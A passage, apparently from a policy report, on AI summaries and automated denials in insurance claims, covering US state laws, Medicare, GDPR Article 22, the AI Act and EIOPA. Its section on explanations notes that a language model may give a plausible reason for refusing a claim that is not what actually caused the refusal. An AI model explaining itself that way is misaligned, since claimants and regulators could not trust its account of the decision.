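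Models leave out some kinds of information more often than others. *Hallucinations and Key Information Extraction in Medical Texts* (2025) tested open-source models on hospital discharge reports. The models covered the reason for admission in up to 83% of cases, but the follow-up in as few as 29%. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that tools which write up consultations most often left out social circumstances, normal findings and the symptoms patients reported. In the burst pipe claim, working heating is a normal finding and the owners reported the power cut, so a model that made the same omissions would leave out the evidence most useful to the owners.

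Language models have been tested much less on insurance files. Funded by a working group of the Casualty Actuarial Society, Lieberthal and colleagues had a language model extract facts and assessments from synthetic injury claims. Two clinicians rated its overall accuracy at 4 out of 5 or better in every category. But a language model had also written the claim documents, using a single profile for each case to keep the facts consistent, whereas in a real file the worker's account may contradict the employer's. The researchers acknowledge that their safeguards cannot fully prevent "coherent-but-incorrect" results when the model misreads a document.

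There is little evidence that summaries change decisions. In the Home Office pilot, officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and in a sample check their decisions were about as good as a comparison group's. But specialists had already removed the 9% of summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete, so the pilot provides little evidence of how officials respond to a bad summary.

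The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says officials must still read all the evidence before they decide. It is hard to see how they could do that and save 23 minutes, unless the summary mainly refreshes their memory of a case they already know, as some users said it did.

Worledge and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment with 206 law students in which AI summaries of legal complaints did not improve speed or quality. Highlighting passages in the original cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. None of these studies removed a decisive fact from a summary to test whether people would reach a different answer. The closest evidence from insurance is the account of Ahmad Jackson, the former adjuster who unknowingly passed on false statements from AI summaries.

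### Controls

Linking each statement to its source passage lets an adjuster check it quickly. Worledge and colleagues built a tool that extracts quotes from the case file, discards any it cannot find in the original, and writes its explanation from the rest. In a trial with 66 law students, those who used the tool were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those who didn't, although they accepted some of its mistakes. The tool also recommended an answer on each legal requirement, so the trial can't isolate the effect of the links. The Home Office left source references out of its pilot tool to keep it simple, and some officials said they saved little time as a result.

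Links from a summary to its source help people catch invented facts, but not omitted ones. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (Farzi, Dietz and Lewis, 2026) describes a prototype that addresses both problems. It flagged a summary's mention of a $10 million life insurance policy because the cited testimony gave the amount but not the type of policy. It also lists facts from the testimony that are missing from the summary. The paper reports no trial with users.

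Adjusters also need access to the full file and enough time to read it. The Los Angeles court's staff spend about four minutes on a case, or less than five seconds a page. An insurer could at least require adjusters to open the original documents before any denial, and set aside time for this. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a medical review, recommends that summaries name their source documents and dates, and separate documented facts from the model's interpretation.

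Software can check for omissions before anyone reads the summary. Lin and colleagues trained a system on thousands of hospital stays to predict which sentences in a patient's notes a clinician would cover in their own summary. For a new patient, a language model then checks whether the summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. This takes less than 20 seconds on average and costs between $0.03 and $0.13 a summary. *CARE* (2026) describes a related method that lets the user limit the average share of real omissions it fails to flag.

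An insurer that copied this approach would probably train the software on adjusters' past notes. If those adjusters seldom recorded evidence in the claimant's favour, the software would learn to treat such evidence as unimportant. The training data should therefore include disputes that claimants won, where someone has already identified the fact that mattered.

The insurer also needs a record of what the adjuster saw. Syfrah includes the registration for a trial of a hospital summary tool, which states that the summaries are "currently not stored in the patient's chart". An insurer that did not store its summaries could not later establish whether the adjuster had seen the remark about the power cut.

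For drafted letters, Coverager suggests keeping the information supplied to the system, the policy documents available to it, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. For other support tools, the record should also include the search results, the claim's place in the queue, the flagged photographs and the documents the adjuster opened. An auditor could then compare the full file on a denied claim with what the adjuster saw, and look for missing facts that favoured the claimant.

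## US laws that reserve claim denials for people

Since 2024, more than a dozen US states have limited health insurers' use of software to refuse claims. Most of their laws cover refusals based on medical necessity. For example, a clinician usually has to be involved if an insurer refuses a knee scan because the patient stopped physiotherapy after three weeks. Software can usually still refuse a claim on its own when the patient's policy had lapsed.

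### Five laws from 2024 and 2025

California's SB 1120 has applied since January 2025, and Maryland later reused much of its wording. The text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024) bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. The clinician must consider the requesting doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The insurer must give the requesting doctor the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a refusal.

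The law covers all software, so even a simple automated rule that rejects any knee scan after less than six weeks of physiotherapy would break it. It is less clear whether software may approve claims. One sentence reserves every "determination of medical necessity" for clinicians, but the older provision it refers to restricts only denials and modifications. Another clause regulates the information on which a tool "bases its determination", which would make little sense if tools could never make one. The law therefore probably allows automatic approvals. The California Department of Insurance's guidance, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), calls all such software "decision support tools".

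Maryland's version took effect on 1 October 2025, according to the Maryland General Assembly's *Health Insurance* (2025). The General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) also bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care, and from replacing the health care provider's role in the process. Insurers must review each tool's performance at least every quarter. They must also report whether they used one "in making the adverse decision", so a model can evidently play some part in a clinician's refusal.

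The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025), in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. This applies to bills after treatment as well as to prior authorization. An earlier draft would have banned the use of AI for such denials, but the final law never mentions AI, so it treats a nurse's recommendation and a model's the same.

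The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 815* bars reviewers from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination", but allows software for administrative support and fraud detection. The law took effect on 1 September 2025 and covers plans issued or renewed from January 2026. The bill as introduced only prohibited using an AI algorithm as the "sole basis" of a refusal. A later draft barred reviewers from using software even to suggest, recommend or assist in one.

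It is unclear whether Texas law lets a physician act on a model's recommendation to refuse a claim. If the recommendation influenced the refusal, the software arguably made that decision in part, and the law's definition of an automated decision system includes software that only suggests or recommends. But legislators removed the words that would have plainly banned suggestions. A cautious insurer would not show physicians the model's proposed denials.

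Nebraska kept the weaker phrase but added other duties. Under the Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025), an AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Counsel Stack's *Nebraska Statutes § 44-5443* (2026) gives the clause's operative date as 1 January 2026. The clause does not cover a fixed rule about six weeks of physiotherapy, because such a rule isn't AI. However, a separate section requires every adverse prior authorization decision to be made by a physician, or by a clinical peer if the person requesting the care isn't a physician. Insurers must tell patients and the public when they use AI in these reviews, and they may not reward reviewers for the number of requests they refuse.

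### Laws passed in 2026

States introduced 45 bills on insurers' use of AI in the first seven months of 2026, according to Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026). Two of the bills that became law are about downcoding, in which an insurer changes the code on a doctor's bill to one for a cheaper service.

| State and law | Effective date | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Only a licensed physician or health professional may deny |
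| Indiana HB 1271 | 1 July 2026 | AI cannot be the sole basis for downcoding without a health professional's review |
| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | AI may review first, but a qualified reviewer or clinical peer must deny or downgrade |
| Minnesota HF 4188 | 25 August 2026 | A licensed physician must review and issue every adverse determination |
| Alabama SB 63 | 1 October 2026 | AI cannot make a coverage decision alone |
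| Colorado HB 1139 | 1 January 2027 | A qualified professional must review before a denial based on medical necessity |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | A clinical peer must take part before a denial |
| Utah SB 319 | 1 January 2027 | The person who denies must use independent medical judgement |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 1 January 2028 | A person must make or review every downcoding decision |

Summaries of these laws can differ on how strictly they limit AI. Manatt Health groups Minnesota's law with those that forbid denials made solely by AI, but the Minnesota Medical Association's *Key MMA Priorities Signed into Law by Gov. Walz* describes a stricter rule, under which AI may not issue an adverse determination at all and the physician must hold a Minnesota licence.

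Several of the laws explicitly allow AI to play a large role. Iowa lets AI do the initial review of a request, and Georgia lets it "participate in decision-making processes", according to the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026). Illinois lets software flag a bill for downcoding, but Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) notes that a person must then apply the current coding guidelines.

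Washington's reporting rule may prove as useful as its limit on denials. Each year, insurers there must report what percentage of their prior authorization denials were aided by AI. Unlike the NAIC's surveys, this figure would count decisions, although it won't separate denials that a model proposed from those where the model only summarised the file. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes a related law in Maryland. Since June 2026, Maryland's insurance commissioner has been able to investigate any significant rise in an insurer's denials, whether or not AI caused it.

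### A signature after ten seconds

Suppose a model reads a request for a knee scan, finds three weeks of physiotherapy instead of the required six, and proposes a denial. On the second page of the request, the patient's doctor has explained that the knee keeps locking. A physician at the insurer reads only the proposal and signs after ten seconds. This is augmentation under the NAIC's definitions, but its legality depends on the wording of the state's law.

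| Legal formula | Examples | Highest level for a denial | Ten-second signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denial solely by AI | Alabama, Colorado | Augmentation | Probably lawful |
| AI not the sole basis | Nebraska, Iowa | Augmentation | Arguably unlawful |
| A clinician must take part in the review | Georgia | Augmentation | Probably lawful |
| A clinician must decide | Minnesota | Augmentation | Lawful in form |
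| A clinician must decide after considering the patient's case | California, Washington | Augmentation | Unlawful |
| A clinician must use independent judgement | Arizona, Utah | Augmentation | Unlawful |
| Software must not even partly decide | Texas | Support, on a strict reading | Unlawful on a strict reading |

These are readings of the statutes' wording, or of summaries of it, and courts could well read them differently.

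A rule against denials made "solely by AI" concerns who decided, while a rule against AI as the "sole basis" for a denial concerns what the decision was based on. In the example, the physician's signature means that a person made the decision, but the physician looked only at the model's proposal, so the proposal was the sole basis. An insurer would reply that the physician also drew on years of training, which is hard to disprove unless the software records which documents the physician opened.

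California's rule is easier to enforce than Arizona's and Utah's, which prohibit physicians from relying solely on the model. California's law lists what the clinician has to consider, including a doctor's recommendation, which they must read to consider. Washington requires its reviewers to consider the same things. But a physician who read the recommendation for two minutes and then agreed with the model would probably comply with both kinds of rule, even if the model's proposal had anchored their judgement.

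Under the strict reading, Texas law bans software from playing any part in the decision. Oddly, a physician who spends an hour on the file would still break the law if the model's proposal contributed to the refusal.

A law that only requires human review is weaker than any of these. According to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions*, an Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, would require qualified people to review each determination but would not require independent judgement or stop them from relying on the AI's output. Georgia's law is a little stronger because it says the AI must not "supersede" the clinical peer's judgement, but this has no effect if the peer never forms one.

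Some of the most practical protection comes from provisions that don't mention AI. In Nebraska, the patient's doctor can ask to discuss a medical necessity refusal with the physician responsible for it, and in California the doctor has the direct number of the person responsible. A physician who signed a refusal after ten seconds would have trouble explaining why a symptom such as a locking knee didn't matter. But the patient's doctor has to make the call, and many won't have time.

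All seven formulas also leave a gap at the level of support. A physician who reads only a summary that omits the locking knee could honestly believe they had considered the patient's circumstances. California's statute requires the clinician to review the patient's history but does not specify whether a summary is enough.

### The case for these laws and the objections

Physicians' groups have done much of the campaigning for these laws. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes HB 2175 as a bill the association introduced. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA Priority AI Utilization Review Language Heads to Conference Committee* cites a 2025 American Medical Association survey in which 74% of physicians said denials had increased over five years and 60% were concerned that AI may increase them further. The *Tracker* kept by Public Citizen, a consumer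 group, argues that AI has already increased denials, often wrongfully, and that it is often unclear whether a person was involved.

The survey measures what physicians have noticed and what they fear. It can't show that AI caused the increase, since insurers can also refuse more requests by tightening their criteria. The complaint about secrecy is stronger, because patients can't see how long anyone spent on a refusal.

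Insurers' most convincing objection is that the new laws duplicate existing ones. Dan Endreson of the Minnesota Council of Health Plans, which represents nonprofit insurers, said that state law already required a licensed provider to make adverse determinations and that the council's members complied, as the Minnesota House of Representatives (2026) reported. Other states had broadly similar rules. California already allowed only qualified clinicians to deny care on medical grounds, and the Arizona House of Representatives noted that Arizona law already required the medical director to sign each written denial. If these older duties had guaranteed a real review, the new laws would add little. The new laws are most useful where they specify what the review involves, as California's does, rather than only repeating that a person must take part.

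Careful review adds a modest cost. Suppose a hypothetical insurer refuses 10,000 of the 100,000 requests it receives each year, and a physician's time costs $150 an hour. Ten minutes on each refusal would cost $250,000 a year, or $2.50 per request received. Ten seconds on each would cost about $4,200. To save the difference, an insurer might settle for a physician's signature, and if the law accepts that, the insurer has no legal reason to pay for more.

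Delay is a fair concern for patients whose requests the model doesn't approve, because they have to wait for a clinician. In most of these states, other patients can still get fast approval. Deadlines limit the wait. In Nebraska, care counts as authorized if the insurer misses its deadline, which gives the insurer a good reason to employ enough reviewers.

Open opposition from health insurers seems to have been mild, perhaps because they believe they already follow these rules. Endreson called AI a "promising technology" for administrative work but said there was a limit to what it could replace. In *Ensuring Transparency in Prior Authorization Act Signed into Law*, Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska welcomed the state's law as a consensus with hospitals and doctors.

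### Medicare Advantage and WISeR

State laws don't apply to everyone with health insurance. Federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare (the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over) run by private insurers. Federal law on employee benefits also exempts employers from most state insurance law if they pay their workers' medical costs themselves.

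The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets the rules for Medicare Advantage. Since January 2024, its regulations have required insurers to judge medical necessity using Medicare's coverage criteria and the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before an insurer refuses a request wholly or partly on medical grounds, a physician or other suitable professional with relevant expertise must review the decision.

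CMS applied these rules to algorithms in a memo to insurers in February 2024. An insurer may use an algorithm to help with a decision but remains responsible for complying with the rules. In one of the memo's examples, software predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The insurer can't end coverage based on that prediction alone and has to look at the patient's actual condition. Using an algorithm that relies on a large dataset instead of the patient's own records would also break the rules. CMS proposed further safeguards on AI later that year but left them out of its final rule in April 2025.

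Under these regulations, the ten-second signature would satisfy, at least in form, the duty to have a physician review the denial. But the decision must also rest on the individual patient's history and clinical notes, so the denial would break that rule if neither the model's output nor the physician's review took account of the locking knee. If the model's output had properly accounted for it, the case against the insurer would be weaker, even though the physician had done no more work.

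Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has long required prior authorization for very few services. That began to change on 1 January 2026 with a trial called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). Private companies in the trial use AI to help review requests for selected treatments, such as knee arthroscopy for arthritis, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Under CMS's plan, only a licensed clinician may decide that a request fails Medicare's criteria, so AI-assisted refusals should count as augmentation at most.

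CMS pays the companies in WISeR a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for performance. This is uncomfortably close to what Nebraska's law forbids, which is paying insurers' review companies based on their volume of denials. A reviewer whose employer earns more when Medicare spends less has a reason to accept an AI model's proposed refusal quickly.

Early evidence on WISeR is mostly about speed and politics, and little of it shows whether the decisions are right. Manatt Health reports that Vertix Health, the company responsible for Washington state, did not meet the 72-hour limit for decisions, and that CMS stepped in. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that WISeR was a "rule" that CMS should have submitted to Congress before starting it. Senate Democrats tried to repeal the model, but the attempt failed on party lines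 in July. A House committee voted to block its funding for 2027, but by late July neither chamber had passed the spending bill.

### Car and home claims, and Florida's attempt

None of the laws in the table gives the homeowners with the burst pipe a right to have a person decide their claim. One likely reason is that health insurance already had a rule that only clinicians could refuse care on medical grounds, so legislators could extend it to software with a sentence or two. Home insurance has no equivalent profession whose judgement settles a claim. Another likely reason is that a court can decide later whether the owners used reasonable care to heat the house, because that is a question about a contract.

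The political pressure and the harm from delay are usually smaller too. Doctors deal with refusals every week and have associations that lobby against them, while most homeowners rarely make claims and do so on their own.

Car and home insurers therefore remain subject to general claims law, including the duty to investigate reasonably before refusing to pay, and to the NAIC's Model Bulletin in states that have adopted it. An automated denial could breach the duty to investigate if the software never collected information about the power cut, but a thorough investigation by software might satisfy it.

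Florida nearly passed a law that went further. *Florida lawmakers propose mandatory human review for claim denials* (Sellers, 2025) reported that House Bill 527 would have required a qualified human professional to make every claim denial in the state. The bill's later version named workers' compensation carriers, insurers and health maintenance organizations (Florida House of Representatives, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*, 2026). They could have used AI to assist with claims, but not as the sole basis for denying a claim or reducing a payment.

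The bill covered reduced payments as well as refusals, so a person would also have had to make any decision to cut the burst pipe claim from $3,000 to $2,500. An insurer could still have paid undisputed claims automatically.

The Florida House passed the human review bill by 108 votes to 0 on 5 March 2026, but it died in the Senate Rules Committee eight days later (Florida Senate, *CS/CS/HB 527*, 2026). The Senate's version died in another committee the same day (Florida Senate, *SB 202*, 2026). The House vote suggests that human review of property claims can attract wide support, but a Florida insurer can still deny a burst pipe claim without it.

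### Colorado and the federal challenge

Colorado regulates insurers' models through separate laws. The Colorado General Assembly's *HB26-1139* (2026) will govern health insurers' utilization review from January 2027. Besides its rule on denials, it requires insurers to disclose which review functions use AI and at what points in the process. A 2021 law forbids insurers of all kinds to discriminate unfairly through algorithms or outside consumer data, including in claims management. In 2025 the state's insurance regulator extended its detailed governance rules from life insurers to car and health insurers. None of these measures guarantees that a person will decide a homeowner's claim.

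Colorado also had a general AI law, SB 24-205, due to take effect in June 2026. Manatt Health reports that the AI company xAI sued to block it on 9 April, the US Department of Justice backed the suit, and a federal court halted enforcement. In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one on automated technology in important decisions. The new law no longer requires impact assessments and usually lets companies notify consumers through a website. It also exempts most organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which applies to health insurers but not home insurers.

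The lawsuit was part of a wider federal effort against state AI laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge laws it considered too burdensome and the Commerce Department to list such laws by March 2026. By late July, the Commerce Department had not published its list, and the Colorado case was the Justice Department's only action under the order. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself.

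The laws on denials look less open to legal challenge than Colorado's old act did. The Justice Department argued that the act violated equal protection because it effectively made developers consider race and sex when designing their systems. A rule that a physician must decide whether a knee scan is necessary does not raise that issue.

Congress could override the states directly. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June would suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, but not laws on their use, so a state could still restrict how an insurer uses a model to deny care. Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft would override state AI laws more generally. Even a broad law might not apply to insurance, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 protects state insurance regulation from federal statutes that don't specifically concern insurance.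 By late July, Congress had passed neither proposal, and the state laws on denials remained in place.

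## European and UK rules on decisions made solely by machine

If the burst pipe were in Lyon and software alone refused the owners' claim, they could usually insist that a person look at it again. None of the US laws on denials gives them that right. It comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Because the GDPR governs the use of personal data, Article 22 applies to home, car and health insurance alike. The UK had the same rule until February 2026, when it adopted a more permissive one.

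### What Article 22 covers

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when three conditions are met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article is worded as a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but the Court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so an insurer can break the rule even if no claimant objects.

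If the software refuses the Lyon claim outright, or misses the damp drywall and values €3,000 of repairs at €2,500, the result is a decision, because the Court reads "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a calculation. The decision is solely automated if nobody reviews it before it takes effect.

An insurer might argue that the partial payment does not meet that second condition. The GDPR's preamble describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour, whereas a model that prices drywall assesses property. The argument is weaker for a refusal based on a fraud score or on whether the owners took reasonable care, because both concern how people behaved. Article 22 itself contains no such limit, so an insurer would be unwise to rely on the argument in either case.

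The refusal easily meets the third condition. It withholds money that the insurer may owe under a contract, and €3,000 is a significant sum for most households. The €500 shortfall is a less certain case. It arguably has a legal effect whatever the amount, because the payment sets the amount the insurer accepts it owes, but a court could find the sum too small to matter.

A case from Austria may help to settle this. In *Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing* (2025), the Austrian Supreme Court (Oberster Gerichtshof) referred a dispute between a consumer association and the online shop Universal Versand to the CJEU. The shop automatically refuses to let some customers pay later or in instalments because of their credit rating. According to CADE's *Austrian Supreme Court asks EU's top court to clarify rules*, the case centres on whether such a refusal significantly affects the customer. A shopper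 who can still buy the goods, but on worse terms, is in much the same position as a claimant whom the insurer underpays.

Read literally, Article 22 also covers automated decisions to pay a claim in full, because a favourable decision has legal effects too. An insurer in the EU would therefore need one of the article's exceptions to make such decisions. The US laws on health claims, by contrast, mostly restrict denials.

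### The exceptions and the rights that come with them

Article 22 allows a solely automated decision when it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract, when EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or when the person has given explicit consent.

The contract exception may cover automated claims decisions, since an insurer that pays a claim is performing a contract, but the automation must be "necessary", and an adjuster could decide the same claim more slowly. After a storm brings in 3,000 claims for spoiled food, the insurer can reasonably argue that it has no other way to pay people promptly, though that argument would be weaker for one burst pipe in a quiet week.

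Under the GDPR, people must be free to refuse consent. A family with a water-damaged kitchen may not feel free to refuse a same-day decision by software if the alternative is waiting six weeks for an adjuster.

Germany used the exception for national law to address insurance directly. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act of 2017 lets insurers automate a decision on benefits when they grant what the claimant asked for. It also lets them automate decisions that apply binding fee scales for medical treatment, provided that a claimant who gets less than they asked for can ask for a person to intervene. This is close to the common view that software may approve claims but shouldn't refuse them, except that it allows automated refusals based on those fee scales.

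Under the contract and consent exceptions, the insurer must at least let claimants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a national law authorising automated decisions must guarantee the same three rights. For the owners in Lyon, the right to express their view may be the most useful, because they can mention the power cut that the software's questions did not cover.

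However, these rights help only claimants who use them, and only after the decision. Minnesota's law requires a physician to review a case before every adverse determination, whether or not the patient complains. In the earlier example of 120 wrongful automatic denials, under Article 22 a person would have to reconsider only the 12 that claimants appealed.

### The stricter rule for health data

Article 22(4) narrows the exceptions for sensitive categories of data, including health data. An insurer may base a solely automated decision on such data only if the person has explicitly consented, or if the processing is necessary for a substantial public interest under EU or national law. Either way, the insurer must have suitable safeguards.

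A contract with the patient therefore doesn't by itself allow an insurer to automate the decision on the knee scan. This applies to approvals as well as refusals, since both would rely on the patient's medical record. The German provision does cover health data, so a German health insurer has more scope to automate such decisions than one in a country without such a law.

The stricter rule can also apply to a property claim. If the owners of the property with the burst pipe were away because one of them was in hospital, and the software considers this when assessing whether they took reasonable care, the decision rests partly on health data. A vet's record doesn't raise the same problem, because the GDPR protects data about people. Allianz's automated pet claims in Germany are therefore legally simpler than medical claims from the pets' owners would be.

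### When a score counts as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA judgment, after the German company that sold the credit score in dispute. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held and to erase some entries she considered wrong. The company told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

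That is close to how the NAIC defines support. The CJEU still held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

The Court's main concern was a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain OQ's score to her. The bank might have to explain it but couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

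The Court did not set a threshold for what counts as drawing strongly on a score. It relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* adds that national courts must decide case by case whether a score played a determining role.

German courts have since disagreed about who must prove that a decision rested on a score. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), the regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth) presumed that a company which pays for scores lets them decisively influence its decisions, unless someone shows otherwise. Three months later, the higher regional court in Munich (OLG München, 2025) required the person affected to show that a decision in their own case rested solely or at least decisively on the score. Most claimants would struggle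 to do this, because the evidence is in the insurer's files.

### A fraud score and a recommended settlement

Suppose an insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor, and 200 of its claims score above 0.8. If the insurer refuses 194 of them without further inquiry, the score has effectively determined those refusals. The vendor would then be making automated decisions and would need its own exception. If investigators instead look into all 200 and the insurer refuses 60, the score has only selected the claims for investigation. Even then, a high score may delay payment for weeks, and a long enough delay could itself be a significant effect.

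An insurer that wants to prove its staff made the decisions needs records of what they examined, because a high rate of agreement with the AI doesn't show whether they opened the files.

It is less clear whether Article 22 covers a settlement recommended by the insurer's own model. The gap that worried the Court arose because three parties were involved, whereas an insurer that runs its own model can explain the result itself, so it could argue that the SCHUFA judgment doesn't apply. But a court would still have to ask whether the decision was solely automated, and it might find that it was even if an adjuster clicked to approve it. According to a briefing published by Mondaq, human intervention must rest on "real reflection and deliberation" and not be merely apparent. On that view, Article 22 would still cover the payment if an adjuster approved the proposed €1,400 without looking at the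 claim.

The NAIC's labels depend on what the software produces and whether a person acts on it. Since SCHUFA, the European test depends much more on how far the output determines the outcome. A fraud score with no recommendation would count as support in Iowa but could be an automated decision in Germany.

A more accurate model is more likely to fall under the rule, because staff have good reason to follow it more often. This is awkward but defensible if the rule is meant to give people rights against whatever decides their case. Avoiding the rule would be a poor reason for an insurer to prefer a worse model, or to have its adjusters disagree with a good one just for appearances.

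### The right to an explanation

In February 2025 the Court ruled on what people can find out about such decisions. The judgment, published by the free online case library BAILII, concerned an Austrian customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

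An expert appointed by the court in Vienna thought she should receive the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be a concise and intelligible explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

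The insurer could give the owners in Lyon a short explanation of that kind, saying that it refused the claim because their thermostat recorded 9°C on the second night and would have paid if the reading had stayed at 12°C or above. The owners could then reply that the power was out. A copy of the model's code would help them much less.

Trade secrets do not justify a blanket refusal to explain. If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austrian law had normally put trade secrets ahead of the right to an explanation, and the Court held that such a general rule is incompatible with the GDPR.

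Language models may make this duty hard to meet. An insurer can recalculate a fraud score with one earlier claim removed and report the difference. A language model asked why it refused a claim will produce a plausible reason, but that may not be what led to the refusal. The Court held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining, so an insurer that can't work out what determined its model's answers should hesitate to let the model decide claims alone.

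The judgment concerned decisions covered by Article 22. If an adjuster actually decides the claim, the owners can still ask for their personal data but have a weaker basis for demanding an explanation of the model. This gives insurers another reason to add a human signature, and makes it more important for courts to check whether the person who signed actually made the decision.

### Attempts to change Article 22

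In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's text would no longer frame Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even when a person could have made it, which would have removed most of the doubt about claims payments.

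EU governments have been less keen on changing Article 22. The presidency of the Council, where they negotiate, circulated a compromise text for discussion in February 2026 (Council of the EU, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII*, 2026). In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a draft compromise that appeared to have dropped the changes. The original article was still in force in September, according to Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*, so insurers still have to work with the old wording.

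### The AI Act leaves claims off its list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties, including one on human oversight, on systems it classes as high-risk. Funds Europe reports that, in insurance, this class covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The Act does not name claims handling, so a model that refuses to pay a policyholder's hospital bill is not high-risk.

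That distinction is hard to defend by the size of the harm, since a refused hospital bill can easily cost more than a higher premium. One possible justification is that pricing can exclude people from insurance altogether, whereas a claimant at least has a contract to enforce.

A claims tool can still be high-risk for other reasons. The Act separately lists systems that recognise emotions, which would probably include software that looks for signs of dishonesty in the faces of people in claim videos. A health insurer's claims model would also be high-risk if the insurer used it to set renewal prices.

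The duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a different part of the Commission's package, became law on 27 July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), listed uses, such as health insurance pricing, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028. These dates change little for ordinary claims models.

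The Act will also give people a right to an explanation, in Article 86, but only for decisions based on the high-risk systems it lists. In EUR-Lex's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), a Bulgarian court asked the CJEU whether that article entitles a phone customer to know how a company's software generated their bills. Phone bills aren't on the list either, so a broad reading of the article could matter to claimants. It is unconfirmed whether the Court has answered.

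### EIOPA's opinion on everything else

On 6 August 2025, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) published an opinion that covers claims models the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025) explains that the opinion interprets existing rules for AI and creates no new ones. Those rules include Solvency II, the EU's law on how insurers manage risk and capital. EIOPA (2025) addressed the opinion to national supervisors, who can raise it with insurers.

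The opinion asks insurers to assess the risk of each AI system and choose controls in proportion to that risk. The controls cover fairness, data quality, record-keeping, explanations, human oversight, accuracy and security. So software that files the owners' photographs needs only light controls. A model that decides whether the owners used reasonable care needs much stronger ones, such as regular testing, records that let someone reconstruct each decision, and staff who can step in.

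Under the opinion, as in the NAIC's Model Bulletin, human oversight is one of several controls, and an insurer can exercise it by monitoring a sample of results. The opinion does not entitle the owners in Lyon to have a person decide their claim, so Article 22 remains their main protection.

### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, on solely automated decisions, with Articles 22A to 22D. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* (Erskine-Fox) gives the start date as 5 February 2026 and notes that the change is not retroactive.

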